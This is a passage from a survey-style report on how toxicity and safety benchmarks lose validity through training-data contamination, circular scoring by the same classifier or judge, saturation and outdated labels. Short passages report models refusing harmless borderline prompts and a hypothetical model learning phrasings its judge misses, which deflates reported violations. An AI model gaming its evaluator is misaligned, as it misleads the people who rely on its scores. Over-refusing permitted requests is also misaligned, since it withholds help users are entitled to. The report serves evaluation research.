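The results of Kini and colleagues are also the best argument for keeping RealToxicityPrompts. On the old prompts, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning more than doubled expected toxicity, while the reasoning-trained models mostly did better on mathematics tests. A developer who looked only at the mathematics tests would have missed the increase in toxicity. Some of that increase could come from models repeating the toxic prompt in their answers, which people could check by reading a sample. But a rise from 18% to 42% is much too large to be explained by a scorer that wrongly flags one text in a hundred.

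A bad result on an old test therefore deserves more attention than a good one. In the Olmo 3 comparison of reasoning models, eight of the nine ToxiGen scores were between 97.4 and 100, and the ninth was 86.4. The eight high scores were too close together to rank those models, but the low score identified one model to examine more closely. OpenAI similarly checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

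The old prompts also suit base models, which have not yet had safety training and simply continue text. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) used them to compare ways of making such models less toxic. It kept only the 1,199 prompts in the "challenging" subset, because even these models already showed low toxicity on the rest. Stanford's AIMS catalog lists RealToxicityPrompts as not saturated, based on results for 42 models on HELM's original leaderboard. Many of those models date from the GPT-3 era, so the listing supports using the test for base models but offers little help in choosing between current assistants.

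## Test data in training, and circular scoring

The old prompts still suit base models, but a base model may have been trained on them, because RealToxicityPrompts consists of sentences from public web pages, which developers use as training data. The scorer can also influence training when a developer uses the Perspective API to choose the training text and later to grade the model, and neither problem is visible in the score.

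### Forms of contamination

On a mathematics test, contamination makes a model look better, because the model can recall the answers. On a toxicity test it can push the score either way, depending on what the training data contain:

- Test text alone: the training data include the benchmark's sentences but no toxicity labels. A model that continues text may reproduce a sentence's original ending, and if that ending is toxic, measured toxicity goes up.
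- Text with labels: the training data include comments together with the annotators' verdicts. A classifier can then recall the right verdict, so its accuracy looks too high.
- Close paraphrases: the training data include reworded or translated test items. The effects are similar, but the overlap is harder to find. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items lifted a fairly small model to GPT-4's level.
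- Safety training on similar prompts: the developer trains an assistant to handle prompts like those in the test. Measured toxicity goes down, possibly by more than it does for other kinds of request.

*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as a leak of information about the correct answer, so test inputs without labels generally don't count. This definition makes sense for labeled comments. It fits RealToxicityPrompts less well, because a prompt there has no correct answer, and a model could memorize how the text continues on the web page it came from.

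Benchmark prompts can end up in safety training data by accident. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a safe model should refuse. The training data already contained 37 of these requests, because both collections draw on public safety datasets. The researchers removed the 37 and all their variants from the test and used the other 403. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) knowingly trained models on 250 harmless but alarming-looking prompts from XSTest, a test of needless refusals, and then included XSTest among its five tests. The paper acknowledges the overlap, but that warning would be lost if someone copied only the XSTest result into a table.

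Training on examples similar to a benchmark's can also raise a model's score, even if the model has never seen a test item. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested four versions of a classifier trained on successive rounds of Dynabench, the collection of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. From the first version to the last, macro F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.81 on Dynabench's test set but barely changed on the dated Reddit posts, going from 0.60 to 0.59.

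Palavalli and colleagues also gave GPT-2 Large extra training before testing it on summaries and reading questions, and found that material similar to the test data often helped as much as the test data itself. Removing exact copies of test items therefore doesn't guarantee that a score will carry over to other kinds of text.

### RealToxicityPrompts and GPT-2's training data

RealToxicityPrompts overlapped with GPT-2's training data from the start. Its prompts come from OpenWebText, an open recreation of WebText, which OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Both collections consist of pages that Reddit users had linked to, from different but overlapping periods. Gehman and colleagues searched for near-duplicates and found at least 2.3 million documents in both collections, an overlap of about 29%.

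If the prompts were a random sample of OpenWebText, GPT-2's training data would have included the sources of about 29,000 of them. The true number could be higher or lower, because the benchmark was designed to include far more toxic sentences than a random sample would. OpenAI had also excluded links from some offensive Reddit communities. Even so, 4.3% of WebText's documents were toxic by Perspective's scores, compared with 2.1% of OpenWebText's. OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on an expanded version of WebText, so GPT-3's training data probably included many of the same pages.

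Keeping the benchmark private wouldn't have prevented this, since the pages were online before the benchmark existed. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination, in which the training data contain a test's source material.

Memorization could matter because many of the original endings are toxic. Half of the full sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only 21,744 of the prompts did. Even allowing for the roughly 1,000 sentences missing from the final dataset, at least 27,000 of the 77,272 non-toxic prompts must come from toxic sentences. A model that recited their endings would often write something toxic after a harmless opening.

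The usual metrics also magnify the effect of occasional recitation. A model with a 5% chance of reproducing a toxic ending on each try has a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 25 tries.

Still, memorization probably isn't the main reason for the high toxicity scores of 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on books, not web pages, yet the model's expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts was 0.58, higher than GPT-2's 0.51. The books also contained a lot of toxic text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap, but it shows that a model can score badly without being trained on the test's sources. A cleaner test would compare GPT-2's continuations of prompts from documents in its training data with its continuations of the other prompts.

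### How researchers look for contamination

The available methods depend on how much access researchers have to the model and its training data:

- Matching text: search the training data for strings that also appear in the test. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, list common rules, such as a match of 13 words in a row or 50 characters. Rewording defeats this method.
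- Matching meaning: convert texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, then have a language model check the closest pairs. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, describe this as a way to catch paraphrases. It is expensive, and it also requires the training data.
- Measuring predictability: check whether the model finds a test item suspiciously easy to predict. This requires only the model's word probabilities, but common phrases are easy to predict even if the model has never seen the item.
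- Prompting for recitation: ask the model to reproduce a test item, or to pick the original from several near-copies. This works even on closed models, but it can miss items that the training data contain in altered form.

Test data in training can be harder to detect for toxicity benchmarks. The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts average 11.7 tokens, so many are too short for a 13-word match with training data unless the researcher first rejoins each prompt with the rest of its sentence. Prompting a model to recite the text may also fail to reveal memorization if the model declines to write slurs.

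Contamination can be hard to detect even with access to the training data. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) reports experiments on GPT-2 models trained from scratch on contaminated data, and concludes that the usual definitions, based on matching word sequences, don't identify contamination accurately. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) argue that finding leaked items gets less reliable as training sets reach trillions of tokens. They add that items can arrive indirectly, through datasets that reuse a benchmark or through training on another model's output. For closed models, Angulo and colleagues recommend recording contamination by test items as "unknown" when nobody can verify its absence.

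### Evidence on toxicity and hate speech datasets

There is little direct evidence on whether toxicity and hate speech datasets have leaked into training data. Sainz and colleagues compiled a public database of contamination reports, which by June 2024 had 566 entries from 23 contributors and covered 91 datasets. Their report lists no toxicity or hate speech dataset among the contaminated test sets. But contributors chose what to submit, and many of the entries concern popular tests of knowledge and reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that toxicity datasets have not leaked.

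In *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 178 items from ToxiGen, the set of machine-written statements about minorities. Their detector makes scrambled copies of a text by swapping words at random. It flags the text as training data if the original is much more predictable to the model than the copies are.

| Model | Share of ToxiGen items flagged as training data |
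|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 45.5% |
| babbage-002 | 33.7% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.1% |

Ye and colleagues describe this as severe contamination in all four models, but the detector isn't accurate enough to support that conclusion. In the paper's tests, it was right 58% to 65% of the time on sets with about equal numbers of seen and unseen texts. If a detector is right 65% of the time on both seen and unseen texts, it wrongly flags 35% of the unseen ones. One might therefore expect the result for babbage-002 even without contamination.

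The higher figure for davinci-002 has another possible explanation. GPT-3 generated the statements in ToxiGen, and a closely related model may predict them easily without having been trained on them.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues found no evidence of contamination in their test of new words. They reasoned that if models had already seen some of the material, changed labels and unusable answers would peak for words from later years, which were less likely to be in the training data, but they saw no such peak. However, the rates for 2023 are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that only eight sentence pairs were from that year, too few to reveal much. The researchers also say that contamination is difficult to rule out.

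Leaked labels probably didn't affect that test, because the researchers labeled the sentences themselves. But the sentences came from Reddit, so some models' training data could have included them.

### How circular scoring works

Circular scoring can make a model's score misleading even if no test item is in its training data. It happens when the same scorer influences what a model learns and then grades that model. Hartmann and colleagues describe how the Perspective API came to filter training text, label data and grade the models built from both.

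Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 20% of harmless text in one dialect but only 1% of other harmless text. For simplicity, suppose also that none of the text is really toxic.

1. Filtering: the developer scores a million documents, 100,000 of them in the dialect, and deletes those the scorer flags. This removes 20,000 dialect documents and 9,000 others, so the dialect's share of the training text falls from 10% to 8.2%.
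2. Steering: the same scorer labels examples as toxic or non-toxic, and the developer trains the model to avoid the toxic kind. The scorer flags the dialect 20 times as often as other text, so the model learns to avoid the dialect. Suppose that only 2% of its output is now in the dialect.
3. Grading: the scorer flags 20% of the dialect output and 1% of the rest, for a reported toxicity of 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.4%.

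A model that still wrote 10% of its output in the dialect would get a toxicity score of 2.9%. The developer would report that the new method had halved toxicity, although neither model wrote anything toxic. A scorer that wrongly flagged 1% of all text, whatever the dialect, would give both models a score of 1%.

Circular scoring also hides toxic text that the scorer misses. If the scorer fails to recognize calmly worded hate speech, a filter that uses the scorer leaves that speech in the training text. The model may learn to write it, and the scorer then gives that output a low toxicity score.

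Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labels in toxicity datasets used to test classifiers usually come from the same annotation scheme as the Perspective API's training data. A high score on such a dataset shows that Perspective learned the scheme, but doesn't show whether the scheme captures toxicity.

Training a model with labels from the tool that scores it doesn't guarantee a low toxicity score. Gehman and colleagues tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, and three of them used toxicity labels from Perspective, which also scored the results. The table shows expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts.

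| Method | Used Perspective's labels | Expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | – | 0.51 |
| Further training on non-toxic documents | Yes | 0.37 |
| Further training on documents marked toxic or non-toxic | Yes | 0.49 |
| Favoring words associated with non-toxic text | Yes | 0.46 |
| Blocking a fixed list of offensive words | No | 0.48 |

Two of the three methods did about as well as the word list, which did not use Perspective. Further training on non-toxic documents did much better. Some of that gain was surely real, since Perspective agreed with human judgments more often than not, but the score alone can't show how much of it came from errors shared by the training data and the scoring.

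Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and a literature search, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Changes in the API's scoring over time would also have weakened the loop. A developer who filtered training data with the 2020 version might have deleted pages about Semen Padang Football Club. The 2023 version no longer rated such text as toxic, so a model wouldn't have scored better for avoiding it.

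### What filtering removes

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues warned that filtering with Perspective could leave minority dialects underrepresented by removing text by African American authors, and could make models work less well for users who aren't white. Google and DeepMind nevertheless reported using Perspective to filter training text, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

Hartmann and colleagues cite two 2021 studies that found evidence of this harm. Xu and colleagues found that methods for making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. Welbl and colleagues found that simple methods, including filtering with Perspective, improved results on RealToxicityPrompts but made models worse at predicting text about marginalized groups or in their dialects. They also found that after strong interventions, human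 raters often disagreed with Perspective's high toxicity scores.

These results fit the example above, though all the harm in that example came from false alarms. Real filters also remove actual abuse, some of which mentions the same groups. A model may therefore get worse at predicting text about a group partly because it was trained on fewer attacks on that group. This explanation is weaker for dialects. Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, so they can't show how much a filter harms a model today.

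Filters don't have to use Perspective. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) used a language model to find undesirable documents, then measured the benefit with the metric from RealToxicityPrompts. This is less circular because the filter and the grader are different systems, but they can still share errors if both react to the same words.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) is a later attempt to make filters more selective. It divides harmful web pages by intent into topical and toxic, so that a page that discusses a harmful subject need not count as abuse. This could keep a news report about racist violence in the training data. It wouldn't by itself prevent the removal of harmless text in dialect, since a classifier can misclassify a friendly post in an unfamiliar dialect as hostile in intent.

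### Judges from the same developer

Scoring can still be circular when a language model replaces Perspective as the judge. This happens if a developer uses the same judge to reward harmless answers in training and to score the final test. The model learns to give answers that the judge rates as harmless, even where those ratings are wrong.

A different judge from the same company is less circular, but the two models may still make some of the same mistakes because they share training text, annotators or a written policy. A judge from another company isn't always independent either. Anyone can download Llama Guard, filter training data with it and then use it as the grader. Developers also train models on the output of other companies' models, which can pass on those models' tendencies.

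How much toxicity judges favor models from their own developers is still unknown. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared 120 toxicity judges, but their comparison can't measure this because Grok 4.1 generated all the sentences and wasn't one of the judges.

Comparing a company's new model with its old one, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, only partly solves the problem, because the judge's errors don't cancel out if one model has had more training against the judge. Suppose an old and a new model each break the rules in 1% of answers. The judge detects 80% of the old model's violations but only 40% of the new one's, because the new model has learned phrasings that the judge misses. The reported rate falls from 0.8% to 0.4%, although the true rate is still 1%.

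A company can still sensibly use its own judge to test whether a model follows the company's policy, since the company decides what the policy means. But that judge is poorly suited to showing that the model is less toxic than a competitor's, because the competitor may have trained its model to follow different rules.

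## How long a benchmark keeps telling models apart

Even with clean training data and an independent scorer, a benchmark is little help in choosing between models that all score about the same. Some safety tests reach this point, called saturation, within a year or two of release, though that estimate depends heavily on how one measures saturation.

### Two lifetimes

A benchmark's scores can stop distinguishing the models people want to compare before or after its labels stop being correct.

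The labels in a test made up of requests for bomb-making instructions could stay correct for decades, because a helpful answer will still be harmful. But the test stops separating models as soon as they all refuse. When Meta revised its hate speech rules in January 2025, some of the labels in datasets based on the older rules became wrong. Classifiers could still get very different scores on such a dataset, but the scores then partly reflected how closely each classifier followed rules that Meta had dropped.

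Outdated labels can also make a benchmark look saturated. If 4% of a dataset's labels are out of date, a classifier that judges every comment correctly by current standards gets 96%, and several good classifiers may cluster around that score. A classifier that gets 98% must reproduce at least half of the outdated labels.

### The saturation index

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models can't be told apart statistically and their scores are close to the highest level observed so far. If the top models are tied but far from any ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may later outscore the rest. They don't require models to match human performance, because models can do better than people and still differ from one another.

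The calculation works as follows:

1. Take the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, as fractions between 0 and 1.
2. Reduce the number of test items, *n*, to an effective number, *n*ₑ = *n*^α. The default is α = 0.5, which gives the square root of *n*.
3. Estimate the standard error of the gap between the two scores, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance if the researchers drew new test items: SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*ₑ].
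4. Divide the gap by its standard error: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.
5. Compute the index: *S* = exp(−*R*²).

The index is 1 if the top five models have the same score, and it approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high from 0.9 up.

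The formula uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark whose scores have stagnated below the actual ceiling also gets a high index. LiveBench, a test whose developers regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%.

### A worked example for a toxicity benchmark

Suppose a toxicity benchmark has 1,000 prompts. The best model gives harmless answers to 99% of them and the fifth-best to 97%. With the default setting, the 1,000 prompts count as √1000, or about 31.6. The standard error is √[(0.0099 + 0.0291)/31.6], or 0.035, and *R* is 0.02/0.035, or 0.57. The index is exp(−0.32), or about 0.72, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated.

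Setting α to 1 gives all 1,000 prompts full weight. The standard error falls to 0.0062, *R* rises to 3.2, and the index is about 0.00004, which is very low saturation. An ordinary significance test would also distinguish the best model, which gave 10 harmful answers, from the fifth-best, which gave 30. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 700 times. With the default setting, the benchmark would need about 140,000 prompts for the same gap to be significant at the usual 95% level.

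Akhtar and colleagues discount the number of items because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. If every item counted fully, they argue, the largest benchmarks would look unsaturated simply because of their size. The discount makes benchmarks easier to compare, but that isn't a statistical reason to count 1,000 prompts as only 32.

There are better reasons to discount a toxicity test's results somewhat. Many prompts are near copies of one another, so 1,000 prompts don't amount to 1,000 independent trials. Adding prompts also doesn't remove the scorer's systematic errors, and the whole two-point gap could come from the scorer raising more false alarms on one model's outputs than on the other's. The right discount depends on how similar the prompts are and how accurate the scorer is, so it will differ between benchmarks.

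The table shows results under both settings for the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues describe in detail. The last column is recalculated from their published figures.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth model | Index, default setting | Index, all items at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
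| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

Akhtar and colleagues found that the order of the 60 benchmarks was nearly the same under the two settings, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. Using the top three models instead of the top five moved about half of the benchmarks to another category.

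The index is therefore reasonable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but poor for deciding whether a particular benchmark can no longer tell models apart. Its category names can also overstate how well a benchmark separates models. By the paper's 95% criterion, two models are statistically similar unless the gap between them is more than 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam is only 1.23 standard errors, but the paper describes the benchmark as having strong power to separate models. The paper also describes the gap on TruthfulQA as larger than the uncertainty, although the gap is 6.7 points and the standard error is 8.6.

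### Results for the 60 benchmarks

With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. These counts could only fall if items were given full weight, and could only rise if the discount were heavier.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% of those over five. The average saturation index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest. The trend isn't statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 60 benchmarks divided into three groups.

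The researchers' choice of benchmarks may have hidden part of the effect of age. They mostly took benchmarks that developers still reported or other researchers often cited, and they required a leaderboard with fairly recent results, so a test that saturated in 2021 and then fell out of use would probably be missing. The study also covers different benchmarks at a single point in time, so it doesn't show how long any of them took to saturate. The figure for the youngest group may be the most useful for planning, since more than two-fifths of those benchmarks had lost much of their ability to separate the best models within their first two years.

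Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression with all the properties they had recorded. Age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The result for size is partly built into the method, because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of items, so two benchmarks with identical scores get different indices if one has more items. A larger test does measure small gaps between models more precisely, but the regression is not independent evidence of that.

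Several common precautions made no clear difference:

- Private test sets: benchmarks with hidden test items were about as saturated as public ones. But only 4 of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a substantial benefit.
- Free-form answers: 31 benchmarks that ask for written answers did no better than 28 with multiple-choice or similar formats.
- Varied wording: 46 benchmarks without fixed sentence templates didn't differ significantly from 14 with them.
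- More languages: multilingual benchmarks were less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

Expert-written benchmarks remained better at telling models apart than others of similar age, which the paper's abstract presents as a main finding. The evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests, because the groups differed significantly in age and the full analysis found consistent effects only for age and size.

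Other definitions of saturation give different lifetimes. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counted a reasoning benchmark as saturated once any model reached 80% accuracy. By that measure, 27 of 52 benchmarks were saturated, including nearly all of those released before 2025. A fixed threshold like this is easy to apply but makes little sense for toxicity, since a model that reached it could still give a harmful answer one time in five.

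None of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied measures toxicity. One, AIR-Bench, is a safety benchmark whose categories come from government regulations and company policies. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, is also related. The study's results may therefore not apply to toxicity tests. A chat assistant can get top scores on many safety tests by refusing to answer, whereas developers can always write harder problems for a mathematics test.

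### Lifetimes of safety benchmarks

The evidence on safety tests comes from individual cases. RealToxicityPrompts came out in September 2020. By mid-2022, two Cohere models had little room left to improve on its toxic prompts, although the benchmark still clearly separated them from OpenAI's GPT-3-era models.

Most of the five tests in HELM Safety had an even shorter useful life. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched the collection on November 8, 2024 (Stanford CRFM, *HELM Safety*, 2024). Three months later, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) noted that many models already scored notably high on HELM's safety leaderboards. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from advanced technology, collected scores from the October 2025 version of HELM Safety for leading models from six companies. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5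 and Grok-4.

| Test | What it covers | Lowest of six scores | Highest of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Requests for harmful help | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Blunt requests about severe harms | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answering questions | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, and unsafe lookalikes | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Prompts from people who tried to provoke harmful answers | 0.96 | 1.00 |

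HarmBench accounted for most of the difference between the models' average scores. GPT-5 averaged 0.98 over the five tests and Grok-4 averaged 0.84, and four-fifths of that gap came from HarmBench. Without it, the six averages would have ranged only from about 0.95 to 0.98. Using the overall score to compare the models' general safety would therefore mostly have meant comparing their HarmBench results.

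Stanford AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, a catalog of results on individual test items, lists four of these tests as saturated, based on 81 models: *SimpleSafetyTests*, *HarmBench*, *XSTest* and *Anthropic Red Team*. This is plausible for SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 items, so scores of 0.97 and 1.00 differ by three answers.

The description of HarmBench as saturated is more surprising, because its scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98 in October 2025. The entries don't define saturation, but a benchmark could be saturated despite such a wide range. If enough models score close to 1, the test can no longer rank the leaders, though it can still identify models that are far behind. HarmBench would have helped a company choose between GPT-5 and Grok-4, but not between two models that both scored 0.98.

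How long HarmBench can tell models apart also depends on how testers run it. HELM sends the benchmark's 400 harmful requests to the model directly. The original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to the requests and grades the answers with a different classifier. A model that refuses every direct request may still comply under some of the attacks, so the original version could tell models apart for longer.

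A benchmark can also look useful for years if nobody adds new models to its leaderboard, which may be why the same catalog lists RealToxicityPrompts as not saturated.

AILuminate, the safety benchmark from MLCommons, grades a model on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent by the share of its answers that break the rules. MLCommons generally sets the grades relative to the results of two openly accessible reference systems. Version 1.0 replaced an earlier version after about eight months, but that version was a trial, so we can't infer from the change how long such a test lasts.

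Relative grades can delay saturation. Suppose the reference systems break the rules in 2% of answers and a new model does so in 1%, so the new model gets a better grade than the references. If MLCommons later switched to references that break the rules in 0.5% of answers, the same model would look worse than the references, and the grades would again separate good models from very good ones. But grades from before and after the switch would no longer be comparable, so a reader of old results would need to know which reference systems applied.

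AILuminate's grades already suggest some crowding at the top. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use. Every tested model did worse when testers used prompts designed to get around its safeguards, and MLCommons has since developed a separate benchmark for such attacks. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* states that the general test uses single artificial prompts and doesn't cover longer conversations.

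Few safety benchmarks have a clear retirement date. Stanford CRFM cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models as of March 2024. Most of the others never became part of the standard set, and they can't have lost their value through saturation by leading models, because nobody had tested those models on them.

Developers also drop tests without explanation. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics on which several models score above 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns that such an omission does not prove saturation, since a developer may also leave out a test because of its cost or an unflattering result. For the same reasons, a missing toxicity score does not prove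 that a toxicity benchmark is saturated.

Saturated tests can also stay in use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) still includes HELM Safety among its indicators for grading AI companies. It also includes newer tests whose scores vary more, such as MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. MASK scores ranged from 9.9 to 58.6, which is enough to separate many companies' models, though the top few could still be close together.

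### Outdated answers in factual tests

How long labels stay correct is easier to study for facts than for toxicity, because researchers can look up what has changed. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five tests of factual knowledge. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, then searched the web for the current answers. One question was which country has the most people. The stored answer was China, but by 2025 the correct answer was India.

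| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive answers out of date in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28% |

These percentages are shares of only the time-sensitive questions. For TruthfulQA, the published percentages are consistent with 160 time-sensitive questions, 59 of them outdated. If the researchers started from all 817 questions, about 7% of the whole test was outdated.

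The 64% mismatch rate for BoolQ is probably too high. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random answers would disagree with the stored ones only about half the time, and the world is unlikely to have changed enough to reverse 64% of them. Some of the mismatches probably come from the search or from the way the researchers compared answers. People who checked a sample of the search results found about 90% of them accurate, so the other figures may also be somewhat too high.

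Because their stored answers were outdated, the benchmarks marked up-to-date answers as wrong on 8% to 24% of time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the test. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five tests. A benchmark with old labels can therefore still separate models, but some of the separation comes from marking models down for correct answers. The same could happen on a hate speech dataset if a newer model recognizes that a group has reclaimed a slur but the stored label still marks it as abuse.

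### A retrieval test that kept its ranking

Changes in the material don't always change how a benchmark ranks models. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied FreshStack, which tests how well search models find the technical documents needed to answer programmers' questions. For 203 questions about the software tool LangChain, they built two document collections, one from October 2024 and one from October 2025. LangChain's own collection shrank by two-thirds in that year. Its share of the relevant documents fell from 51% to 25% because other projects now covered much of the same material.

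The researchers ran 14 search models on both collections and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On one common measure, the share of relevant documents that a model finds in its first 50 results, τ was 0.978, so only one of the 91 pairs of models changed order. On two other measures, τ was 0.846 and 0.692, so 7 and 14 pairs changed order.

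Kuissi and colleagues had a language model judge again which documents were relevant in each collection, rather than reusing the old labels. Their result is encouraging because it shows that a benchmark can keep its ranking after a year of heavy change if someone refreshes the labels. It doesn't show that the old labels would have worked on the new documents. A year is also short compared with the six years since RealToxicityPrompts came out.

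### Why toxicity labels are harder to update

A fact usually has one current answer that anyone can check, and when that answer changes, it is because the world has changed. A toxicity label records people's judgment of a text, so updating it means asking people again. As earlier sections described, the new answers may differ because of a different panel, different instructions or inconsistency. If three out of five people now call a comment harmless, the majority may have flipped only because one person's mood changed.

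It is also harder to know which toxicity labels to check. A question about the most populous country is obviously time-sensitive, but most comments give no such sign that their labels could become outdated. Searching for reclaimed slurs and new insults would find some candidates, but it would miss remarks in ordinary language that have become more acceptable or less acceptable to readers.

Researchers can keep a factual question valid by adding a date. The answer to "Which country had the most people in 2020?" won't change. A toxicity label can have a date too, but it then records only what a certain group of people thought at the time. A dated label is useful for studying history, but not for testing whether a 2026 model offends readers in 2026. Raters today also can't reliably supply a missing label from 2016, because they would have to guess how people reacted then.

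Automatic relabeling worked for the document search, but it is riskier for toxicity benchmarks. A judge's values matter far more in deciding whether a comment is rude than in deciding whether a document contains a certain fact. When Yue had Claude Haiku 5.5 relabel comments from Civil Comments, the model labeled almost three times as many toxic as the human majority had. Refreshing a benchmark this way would produce consistent labels, but they would follow the model's standard.

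Toxicity labels should be easy to keep current when they follow a written policy, because a team can look up the changes in the policy and recheck the items they affect. Teams have no such document to consult when the labels are meant to capture what ordinary readers find offensive.

### When saturation is good news

Developers aim to saturate safety tests. If a benchmark covers the right behavior and grades it accurately, near-perfect scores mean that models have mostly stopped doing something harmful. Akhtar and colleagues similarly argue that convergence near the ceiling of an ability test is progress if it reflects mastery of the task. A saturated test can no longer rank the leading models, but Ulurmak and Kurban note that it can still be valid. Saturation only weakens conclusions drawn from small differences in score. Such conclusions are common, and the same survey cites a review of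 445 benchmark papers in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A high average can also hide a serious failure. If a benchmark has 100 prompts about each of 13 groups, a model that fails on 13 of the prompts about disabled people and no others scores 99%. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found a similar pattern in 21 open-weight models on four test sets, including ToxiGen. The models often refused even harmless prompts about prominent racial and religious groups but gave much weaker protection against attacks on disabled people.

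Models can reach a ceiling on safety tests by refusing too much. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares fixed safety tests with freshly generated ones. On the fresh tests, the Qwen 3.5 models had safety scores of 98% to 99% but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless borderline questions. Across the models tested, those with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless questions (rank correlation 0.84). Most models also changed rank between the fixed and fresh tests, by an average of 2.65 places and at most 7.

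A yes-or-no grade can also hide differences between models. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology questions, 9 of 18 leading models partly complied with some requests that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A count of refusals can't show this partial compliance. The same may be true of toxicity tests, because an assistant that declines to write an insult and then offers a milder one has neither refused nor fully complied.

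Some items can still separate models after a benchmark's total score has saturated. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed biology benchmarks item by item and found that many tasks were no longer informative, but a group of difficult ones still separated the models. A toxicity benchmark may contain a similar group of prompts. If models' scores differ on only 30 of 1,000 prompts, those 30 are the ones worth reading, but they are too few to rank the models reliably, and some of the differences may come from wrong labels or scorer errors.

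## Ways to keep a toxicity benchmark usable, and when to retire it

Most repairs address only one or two of the reasons a benchmark loses validity. Some also make new results harder to compare with old ones, so a team has to decide what it will use the benchmark for before choosing a repair.

| Repair | What it helps with | What it leaves untouched | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring stored outputs | Scorer drift | Outdated prompts, contamination | Someone must have kept the texts |
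| Recording the scoring date | Spotting scores that may not be comparable | The drift itself | Almost nothing |
| Fixing an open-weight scorer's version | Scorer drift, loss of the scorer | Language drift, norm drift | Errors that grow with time |
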